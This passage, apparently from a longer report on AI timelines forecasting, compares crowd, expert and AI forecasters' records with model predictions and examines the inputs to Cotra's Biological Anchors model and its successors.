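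These results show that the community knew something about AI, but not that it could correct a good model, since a flat distribution is easy to beat. The questions also ranged from capabilities and hardware to new laws, company strategies, and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus warned that a good record across all of them did not guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

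*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a newer survey with questions more directly about AI capabilities. Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts (including computer scientists and economists), superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Because the panel answers dated, numerical questions, researchers can check its median forecasts the same way they check a model's.

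The 3.4-hour forecast comes from the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Superforecasters gave a median of 3.5 hours and the public gave 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that nearly all the growth the experts expected by December had appeared within three weeks.

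In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several other forecasts in October. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, is on the panel, so he could also score his own answers. He had forecast 6 hours for the same time-horizon question, with a range of about 5 to 9, and thought in October that this was on track. Lowering the simple model's forecast of 6.4 hours toward the experts' median would probably have made it less accurate.

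| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, 2026 | Experts: 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most of the panel | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
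| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance, end of 2025 | Most of the panel: 4% | 5.7% |

The programming result looks worst for the experts, who had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But the benchmark is noisy. A reader commented on the post that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct solutions and the experts' 14% meant about two. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15.

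The panel members also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the programming benchmark by 2030. The institute hopes to identify the people who did best on such questions and see what else they believe. A modeller may learn more from comparing a model's forecasts with that group's than with the whole panel's.

### A crowd's answers need not fit together

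The eighth survey also asked when an AI would first reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen by 2030. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The experts' two medians imply that growth would slow to about a fifth of its speed after 2026. The horizon would double about every seven months as it rose from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but would then need more than three years per doubling to reach 8 hours at the end of 2030.

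Some experts may have expected a slowdown, while others may have answered each question separately, without working out what one answer implied for the other. The median on each question may also come from a different person. A timelines model can't be inconsistent in this way, because one set of equations produces both numbers. A researcher who finds a gap between a model's forecasts and a crowd's should therefore check whether the crowd's forecasts are consistent with each other.

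The panel's date for AGI also needs careful reading, because it is conditional on AGI happening at all. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists gave the probability that most of them would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance of it happening after 2065. The median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047.

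The year 2050 is thus a conditional median. Multiplying by 80% gives the rough probabilities that are comparable with the output of an ordinary timelines model:

| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall median falls between 2050 and 2065, several years after the headline figure. A note to the same post gives another definition, under which AI must outperform the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work. That is a higher standard of skill and would justify a later date.

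The panel's forecasts have been moving toward faster progress. In mid-2025, its members first rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among the people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A modeller who had adjusted a fast model to match the 2025 forecasts would have had to reverse part of that adjustment to match the later ones.

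### Several misses, perhaps one cause

Most of the inaccurate forecasts in Todd's comparison predicted too little progress. The main exception was AI company leaders, who were only slightly too optimistic. The low forecasts may reflect a single mistake. In early 2025 AI had been improving faster for about a year, and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one, which then continued. Underestimating the faster trend would make forecasts of mathematics, programming, time horizons and revenue all too low. By the formula in the previous section, four outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.6 independent ones.

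He also admits to misreading benchmark scores. He argues that on a test of very hard problems, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. Someone who sees a gain of two percentage points and expects another two will forecast far too low a score. This mistake, too, would affect several benchmarks in the same way.

Errors that share a cause are weaker evidence that these people are poor forecasters, because anyone can misjudge one trend. But the shared cause does less to make the crowd a reliable check on a timelines model. Such models disagree about the speed of AI progress, so a crowd that has misjudged that speed will be wrong about most of the models' intermediate predictions.

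Timing also exaggerates the pattern. Several of these questions ask for the highest score or longest horizon by the end of 2026. A new record can exceed a forecast at any time, but a forecast can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. An early review will therefore find mostly underestimates, even if the final errors are balanced. A median should also be too low about half the time, so a fair assessment needs the whole distribution. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell inside his stated interval, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

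Crowds don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI found that forecasters overestimated 2025 progress on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The best score began at 72%, and many people expected it to reach nearly 90%, but it ended closer to 80%. Some had reasoned that companies were training their models specifically for the benchmark, and others that scores usually rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the range. Epoch AI's writer thought these arguments were good and was puzzled that they failed. According to Todd, most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

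The second premise is therefore only partly true. The crowd's recent forecasts have been better on the wider economy than on hard mathematics and programming, where AI improved fastest. In those two fields, the crowd's record gives little reason to abandon a model that predicts faster progress than the crowd does.

### What the crowd has read

Independence is harder to check, because forecasters rarely say where their numbers come from. A few extreme forecasts have little effect on the community prediction because it is a median, but it can move a lot if many people adopt the same number. Suppose 100 people forecast a time horizon, and a model gives 40 hours, which is higher than any of them would forecast without reading about it. If 30 of them adopt the model's number, the median rises to about the 71st percentile of the other 70 forecasts. If 51 adopt it, the median is exactly 40 hours,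 whatever the other 49 forecast.

Forecasters who have read a model may copy its number, which makes their agreement with it less informative. Their disagreement can be more informative, because if they still give a very different number, they may have found a flaw in the model's argument and may explain it in the comments below the question. Forecasters who have never heard of the model may disagree only because they lack its data. To tell these cases apart, a modeller can save the community prediction just before publishing the model and compare it with the prediction a month later.

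Crowds also influence each other and share sources. Dominus quotes a superforecaster who thought a market price of 36% was "about right", and another who moved toward a more confident crowd. A model and a crowd that both extrapolate METR's measurements will agree even if the measurements are wrong.

Different crowds also give different forecasts. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard of the predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of that name, reports that in February 2026 about 2,000 Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. That median is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050, so a model that gives 2040 is late compared with Metaculus but early compared with LEAP. The gap is partly due to definitions, since Metaculus asks when AI will pass a set of tests, while LEAP asks when it will be able to do nearly every office job at a competitive price. The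 forecasters themselves may also contribute to the gap, because Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, while the institute recruits its panel.

### Rewards that come late or never

A proper scoring rule encourages honest and careful forecasts only if the score matters to the forecaster. A careless answer to a question about next month soon loses points or prize money, but the reward for a good answer about 2050 is decades away. At an interest rate of 5%, $100 paid in 2050 is worth about $31 at the end of 2026, and $100 paid in 2100 is worth less than $3. If a week of research would raise a forecaster's expected reward in 2050 by $100, that week is worth no more than $31 today, and many questions that resolve sooner will pay better.

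The delay can distort a prediction market's forecast. Suppose a share pays one dollar in 2046 if AGI has arrived by then, and every trader thinks this is 60% likely. If they could earn 5% a year elsewhere, they would pay only about 23 cents for the share, and an outsider who read the price as a probability would conclude that they thought AGI was unlikely by then. A market can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money it holds. Metaculus users don't tie up money in their forecasts, so they avoid this problem, but they still get little reward for careful research.

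Some rewards will never arrive, because the platform may close, administrators may annul the question, or the forecaster may die. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe can't expect to collect a reward after it. Forecasters therefore have little reason to return to a long-running question and update their answer. The result is visible in the question about competition-level programming (see the section on resolution criteria), where a quarter of the crowd's probability was on dates that had already passed.

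An organiser could pay forecasters sooner by scoring them against a later crowd forecast instead of the outcome. But this rewards them for guessing what others will say, and the best strategy may be to copy a well-known expert or the model's authors. Predicting the crowd can also conflict with predicting the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's experiments, reports that Metaculus researchers optimised an AI forecaster's prompt to bring its answers closer to the community prediction. The new prompt beat the old one by that measure, but in a live tournament of about 350 questions it earned 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the old prompt.

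A series of short-term questions rewards forecasters sooner, which is another reason to ask about a model's intermediate predictions. But the results don't show how well the same people forecast over longer periods. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute expects its questions about 2030 to provide some evidence on that.

### AI forecasters against top humans

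An AI forecaster can work on dull questions without a prize. It is usually a language model inside a program that searches for news, makes several forecasts and combines them. In October 2025 superforecasters were still more accurate than AI. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model tested (lower is better).

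Metaculus has compared AI systems with its Pro Forecasters, who have excellent records, on new questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus gave ten Pros 99 of the questions the AI systems were answering, and hid the Pros' forecasts so that nobody could copy them. It combined the ten best AI systems into one team and the Pros into another. The result is the AI team's log score minus the Pro team's, multiplied by 100 as in the Peer score, so −20 on yes-or-no questions means that the Pros typically gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times as much probability as the AI team did.

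| Tournament | AI team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest result. The Pros' lead was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). That doesn't prove that the teams are equal, because the estimates are imprecise. The spring result, for example, had a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Four of the ten Pros still individually beat every AI system in the summer.

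Other evaluations are more favourable to AI. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above them on questions from markets and platforms. By November, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters matched or beat top humans on traditional questions.

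Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its post *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts on ForecastBench date from July 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how superforecasters would do on the newer questions that AI systems answer. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts in teams. One AI model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, which suggests that the model added little of its own. Dominus notes that the superforecasters saw the prices too, and finds that both they and Cassi's system did slightly better than those prices. But the human result is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

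Results from open tournaments are inconclusive. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compared such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen, a company that builds one of the leading systems. The Metaculus tests against the Pros are the strongest evidence, because both sides answered the same new questions at about the same time. They suggest that the best AI systems are now close to the best human teams on questions that resolve within a few months.

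Researchers can't easily extend the test to longer periods by asking AI systems to forecast past events, because the answer may be in a model's training data or its search tool may find a page written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives little weight to earlier claims of superhuman forecasting for this reason. So an AI system's ten-year forecasts about AI are as untested as anyone else's.

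### Cheap answers about a model's own predictions

AI forecasters make it affordable to ask questions that no human crowd would bother with. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander described getting a forecast from FutureSearch's system in five minutes for $8, with an explanation and 212 sources. Hiring human superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $8 each, a modeller could ask 200 questions for $1,600, covering every input and a separate intermediate prediction for each quarter. If an answer differs from the model's, the explanation may point to a fact that the modeller missed.

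People can also forecast the same questions. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lets readers compare probabilities from Metaculus and from the AI systems of Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, with experts' forecasts for some of the events. Bright Line Watch studies the health of US democracy, but the same kind of comparison would work equally well for a timelines model. Agreement between AI systems deserves some caution because they may rely on the same underlying models and news. Adding more systems doesn't necessarily help either. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the Pros, much worse than the team of the best ten.

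Many of a modeller's questions are conditional, such as how long the time horizon will be if spending on training doubles. AI systems can answer these immediately, but the answers may be poor. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters.

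AI forecasters don't reliably predict AI progress either. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Todd reports that an AI seems to have solved one in September, though formal validation could take several years. Some experts Alexander spoke to don't think such misses show that AI is especially hard to forecast, and a single 5% event is weak evidence by itself. But if the solution holds up, the forecasters erred toward underestimating AI, as in most of the misses in Todd's comparison.

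One reason may be that developers teach their systems the habits of good human forecasters. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own AI forecasters includes an instruction to give extra weight to the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sound advice for elections and wars. But when a quantity doubles every few months, the status quo is its rate of growth, and a forecaster who favours its current level will keep forecasting too low.

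Progress in AI forecasting offers a small test of crowd forecasts against a model. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute fitted a straight line to past ForecastBench scores, which implied that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. LEAP panellists later forecast when AI would beat the benchmark's superforecaster score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the medians published in February 2026 as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. By July the institute thought that parity had probably arrived. The straight line was therefore closer than any of the three groups, though beating a score is a stricter standard than matching it, and several superforecasters had warned that the benchmark's design favoured AI.

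## Testing a model's inputs: the Biological Anchors report

Forecasters can answer questions about the quantities that a timelines model takes as inputs. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) put a set of such answers into Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model, which moved the model's median date from 2050 to about 2090. Measurements of AI progress since 2020 suggest an earlier date, around 2030.

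### How the model reaches a date

Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started with how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew the figure, so she made six comparisons with nature, the "biological anchors" of the title. Several assume that the system needs about as much computing power as a human brain, but differ in the length of the tasks it must learn, from seconds to years. Longer tasks need more computation because the system must finish each one before it gets feedback. The most extreme anchor counts all the computation that animals' nervous systems have done over evolutionary history, nearly all of it in tiny worms called nematodes. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution, with a median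 of about 10^35 operations, a trillion times the 10^23 or so that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

Cotra then estimated how much computation a dollar would buy. In a 2022 revision, she put this at 3.8 × 10^18 operations in 2025, with the price halving every 2.5 years. The revision corrected three things in her 2020 figure. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid only a half to a third of the rental price she had assumed, and training runs used about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. With these corrections, a dollar buys 6 to 13 times as much computation. She considered her hardware forecasts the least reliable numbers in the report, especially those for years after 2040.

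For spending, she assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The cost would then double every two years until 2040 and more slowly after that, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

The last input is algorithmic progress, which lowers the computation needed for a given result. Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. Hernandez and Brown retrained six classifiers until each matched the accuracy that one called AlexNet had reached in 2012 on ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures. The best classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

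Cotra lengthened this to between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but can't do the same for transformative AI, because nobody has trained such a system. It might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints from her report, she wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and expected many readers to change her assumptions.

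The model multiplies the last three inputs:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020

For 2025, a billion dollars buys 3.8 × 10^27 operations. If better algorithms had halved the requirement twice since 2020, those operations would achieve as much as 1.5 × 10^28 operations with 2020 algorithms. The model's probability for 2025 is the share of the requirements distribution that lies at or below that number. Repeating the calculation for later years gives about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. These are probabilities that somebody could afford the necessary computation, not that anybody will have built the system. Cotra gave 2050 as her own median in 2020 and moved it to 2040 in 2022.

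### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. The tournament had four stages, and the organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Teams debated in writing and summarised their reasoning on every question. Forecasting ended on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

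Three of the questions were close to Cotra's inputs:

- How much will the largest AI experiment spend on computation by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050?
- What will be the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing speed on a widely used processor by the same dates?
- By the end of 2024 and 2030, how many times less computation than AlexNet will a system need to match its accuracy on ImageNet?

Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these questions. Hadshar grouped all the experts together because too few AI specialists answered to be analysed separately.

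The participants forecast levels on particular dates, but Cotra's model needs rates of change. To convert one into the other, a researcher counts how many doublings separate two forecasts:

doubling time = years between the dates ÷ log₂(later forecast ÷ earlier forecast)

The superforecasters' median forecast for spending on computation in the largest AI experiment was $35 million for 2024 and only about $300 million for 2050. This implies that spending would double every 8.4 years.

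| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' medians |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Some of the differences come from the wording of the questions. The tournament question used a chip's retail price at launch, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get, which explains much of the fivefold gap in operations per dollar. She also counted efficiency gains specific to machine learning, which the price question left out. The algorithms row compares a forecast for one image benchmark over six years with an estimate for transformative AI over 75 years.

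The disagreement about spending was larger. Cotra asked how much a company would pay for a system that could transform the economy, and worked backwards from that. Many forecasters started from the cost of existing projects and applied a modest multiplier. Some thought training costs had levelled off at around $10 million, that companies would soon run out of text to train on, or that cheaper chips would remove the need to spend more.

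### Forty years from five numbers

With everything else in Cotra's model unchanged, the two sets of inputs give these results:

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Their most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Their most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

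By a rough calculation, spending growth is the largest single cause of the forty-year difference, followed by the price of computation. With Cotra's inputs and no cap on spending, the largest training run of 2050 would use about 4 × 10^33 operations. The superforecasters' inputs give about 2 × 10^28, more than 200,000 times fewer. The faster algorithmic progress they forecast offsets a factor of only about 160, if Cotra's halving time is three years.

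This exercise was a sensitivity analysis, in which a researcher changes a model's inputs to see how far the output moves. It showed that, under Cotra's requirements distribution, the output depends heavily on how fast spending grows. Because the exercise compared one set of opinions with another, it could not show whose inputs were right. A later median would have corrected Cotra's only if the superforecasters knew more than Cotra about these quantities, and their 2024 spending forecast had already proved too low by the time Hadshar published.

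Nobody in the tournament had forecast 2090 either. When the organisers surveyed the superforecasters afterwards, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while the model with their inputs gives about 35%. Definitions may explain part of that gap, since the survey counted AI as transformative only if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year. But the superforecasters also gave only a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, defined in a way that would include cheap AI able to replace human labour. They evidently did not accept the rest of Cotra's model, so the date of 2090 combines her view of what AI requires with their view of what companies will spend.

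The superforecasters, like the LEAP experts, were not entirely consistent in their forecasts. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance of economic growth above 15% in any year by 2100, slightly lower than the chance they gave of this happening by 2070.

Hadshar treats the "aggressive" and "conservative" rows as roughly a 90% confidence interval for the median estimate. To get the aggressive row, the analysts combined the cheap end of the forecasters' range for hardware with the high end of their ranges for spending and algorithms. If each extreme had a 5% chance and the three were independent, all three would occur together about once in 8,000 cases. The interval is therefore much wider than a 90% range for the model's output. Even the aggressive row gave a median of 2065, later than Cotra's.

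The tournament had no question about the model's most influential input, the amount of computation that transformative AI requires. Hadshar warns that the model is very sensitive to this input. If the requirement is low enough, transformative AI could arrive very soon even if spending grows as slowly as the superforecasters expect. One reader changed only Cotra's distribution for this requirement and got a median arrival date of about 2030.

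### The same answers in another model

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, released in May 2023, resembles Cotra's but replaces the biological anchors with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's training computation and its performance. Hadshar repeated the substitution with the tournament's forecasts for spending and algorithmic progress:

| | Epoch AI's default inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
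|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Epoch AI's defaults extrapolate past trends and do not represent its staff's overall opinions. Growth in spending was again the main reason for the difference. The superforecasters' inputs gave a median of about 2090 in Cotra's model and 2065 in Epoch AI's. These medians differ mostly because the models use different estimates of the computation required and different values for inputs the tournament did not cover. A crowd's answers about inputs therefore cannot determine the median date without agreement on the rest of the model.

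### What happened to effective compute

By 2025, researchers could compare some of the inputs with five years of data. John Crox did this for Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model.

Davidson kept Cotra's approach to the computation required but added the effect of AI on AI research. His report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, starts from a system that can readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks people were paid for in 2022, weighted by their economic value. His best guess is that a system able to do all of them needs 10,000 times as much effective compute. The report assumes that developers can build that system by improving and enlarging existing kinds of AI. As AI systems become more capable, they take over more of the work of improving algorithms and chips, and investors spend more on training, so progress accelerates. Adding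 this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's estimates for recent years. In February 2026 Scott Alexander used the comparison to review Cotra's model on Astral Codex Ten, since the two models shared most of their assumptions about growth:

| Yearly growth factor | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
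| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation. They left out the length of training runs, which companies were extending, so their estimate of physical computation was somewhat too low. Their larger error was in algorithms, which accounted for a factor of 2.3 in the threefold shortfall in yearly growth, while everything else accounted for a factor of 1.3. Crox's own figures for Davidson's model were 2.5 against about 12, which would make the shortfall even larger.

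Because growth compounds, an error in the yearly rate has a large effect on dates. The trillionfold increase in effective compute between GPT-3 and Cotra's median requirement would take almost 22 years at a growth factor of 3.6 a year, but under 12 years at 10.7. Steady growth from 2020 would reach the requirement in 2041 at the slower rate and 2032 at the faster one. Cotra's date was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow.

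Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. That date comes from Crox, who changed both the growth rates and the computation required. In the interactive version of the model that he used, full automation of the economy originally came around 2040. The faster growth rates alone moved it to late 2034. Lowering the computation required by a factor of 5,000, from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, moved it to 2032 on its own. Both changes together gave late 2028, and Crox's average over three scenarios, some with slower growth, was 2030.

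The growth rates come from data, although Epoch AI estimated the rate for algorithms from a limited number of models and could not fully separate better algorithms from better training data. The lower requirement, by contrast, is based on Crox's judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, combined with Davidson's assumptions about how much more computation full automation would take. Crox acknowledged that the share was hard to establish empirically.

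Outcomes have therefore shown that one of Cotra's inputs was badly wrong, but they have not confirmed the corrected model. Alexander notes that its date of 2030 matches what many people now expect, but this again compares the model with opinion. The corrected growth rates were fitted to data from 2020 to 2025, so the same data cannot test them.

### Would a platform question have caught the error?

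The tournament did ask about algorithmic progress, and the superforecasters' answer was closer to Epoch AI's estimate than Cotra's was. A halving time of 1.6 years means that algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year. Using the model's growth in physical computation with different values for algorithms shows how much that would have helped:

| Source of the algorithmic rate | Yearly improvement | Years to a millionfold increase |
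|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1.3 | 10.8 |
| Superforecasters' forecast for ImageNet | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| ImageNet trend, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 | 8.9 |
| Epoch AI | 3.0 | 6.5 |

Using the superforecasters' figure corrects less than a third of the error in years. Even a perfect forecast that the old ImageNet trend would continue corrects less than half. Cotra lengthened the halving time, which explains about a third of her error in the rate itself. The rest comes from the trend she started with.

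Alexander's explanation is that algorithmic progress is about ten times faster on some tasks than on others. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for reaching AlexNet's accuracy, while the most advanced systems still had much room to improve. If he is right, a question about ImageNet would have tested Cotra's source but not the input she needed.

The tournament question's data source was also a problem, because it was a table that OpenAI had last updated in May 2019. Some forecasters noticed that nobody had submitted new entries, and Hadshar records that the lowest forecasts assumed nobody would work on the problem any more. Extrapolating the old trend gave factors of 382 by 2024 and 9,768 by 2030. But with no new entries, the table would still have shown a factor of 44 at the end of 2024, and anyone who relied on it would have concluded that algorithms had stopped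 improving.

More data would have given a much better estimate, even for image models. In December 2022, Epoch AI estimated from a larger sample of image classifiers that the compute requirement had been halving every nine months. This is a factor of 2.5 a year, close to the factor of 3.0 it later found for language models. So Cotra's choice of an easy benchmark may matter less than Alexander suggests, and the small sample of six systems may matter more.

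A question aimed directly at the input would have compared language models. In mid-2020, for example, a platform could have asked:

> As of 1 July 2023, how many times larger will GPT-3's training run be than the smallest training run known to match GPT-3's published scores on a fixed set of language tests?

Cotra's halving times imply a factor between 1.8 and 2.8 after three years, while Epoch AI's rate implies 27. A measurement near 27 would have been strong evidence against her input within three years of her report, even if it had been off by a factor of two or three. But to measure this, somebody would have had to train or find a model that only just matched GPT-3, and developers were beginning to keep their training details secret. The test sets would also have had to stay out of the new models' training data.

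Someone would first have had to think of asking the question. Cotra had given a clue in the report by saying that algorithmic progress was the part she had researched least. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, pointed this out in a critique mainly about the price of computation. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data than Cotra, later guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed in the model.

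Hobbhahn also explained why the danger had not shown up in the model's own results. The model used single values for hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency instead of probability distributions, so its range of dates was too narrow. It assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. If the algorithmic rate had ranged from 1.2 to 3 a year, a formal sensitivity analysis would have shown how much the headline date depended on it. A modeller could use such an analysis to decide which platform questions to write first, starting with inputs that have a large effect on the date and little research behind them.

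Taken together, the tournament's answers would have made the model less accurate. The superforecasters were closer to the truth on algorithms, but their low spending forecasts had a much larger effect and moved the median forty years in the wrong direction.

### A wrong input or a wrong structure?

If one bad number caused the model's error, replacing that number fixes the model. Some critics think instead that the model's basic design was wrong and that the corrected version gives a plausible date only by coincidence.

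Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued at the time that no one could work out how much computation a machine would need from comparisons with brains and evolution. He also expected researchers to find a fundamentally new approach before the existing one succeeded, which would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such approach has appeared. AI has improved through larger training runs and better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed. Still, Alexander concedes that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date than Cotra's.

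The main candidate for a new approach is test-time compute, which means letting an AI model do more computation while it works on an answer. It became important in 2024, around when METR's time horizons began to grow faster. Cotra's model counts only the compute used in training. Some of Alexander's critics argue that test-time compute explains much of the recent progress, so Cotra's model was nearly right partly by luck. Alexander considers the change too small to matter much on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Others add that the method soon becomes expensive, because users pay for the extra compute every time the AI answers. Researchers could test this dispute with forecasting questions about the time horizons of AI systems trained with similar amounts of effective compute. If the horizons differ greatly, training compute alone is a poor guide to ability.

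Errors in the anchors may cancel out. According to Alexander, keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain learning tasks that last hours or days, would barely change the model's dates, because the highest and lowest anchors balance. He says he cannot tell whether this is due to good design or luck. If the anchors are guesses unrelated to the right answer, averaging them only makes the result look more reliable.

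David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific objection, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* and said he had not heard before. To convert the brain's computation into a requirement for AI, Cotra had to estimate how much less efficient AI would be than a brain. She settled on a factor of about 300, give or take a factor of ten. Her reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, as well as the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these had little to do with the machine learning algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same figure twenty years earlier or later.

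This matters because the model treats the figure as the requirement in 2020 and reduces it each year as algorithms improve. Suppose somebody had made the same comparisons in 2000. At Cotra's rate of 1.3 a year, they would have expected algorithmic progress to cut the requirement by a factor of about 190 by 2020. At Epoch AI's rate of 3.0, the factor would have been about 3.5 billion. Two analysts with the same method and evidence would disagree by these factors about the requirement in 2020 only because they wrote in different years. Correcting the algorithmic rate makes this problem worse, because the starting year matters more when algorithms improve faster.

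Schneider-Joseph's objection means that better growth data alone cannot repair the model, though the objection does not show whether the requirement is too high or too low. The growth still has to start from a figure tied to a particular year. Crox's recalculation avoids some of this difficulty by starting from what 2024 systems could actually do, but it depends on his estimate of the share of research tasks they could automate.

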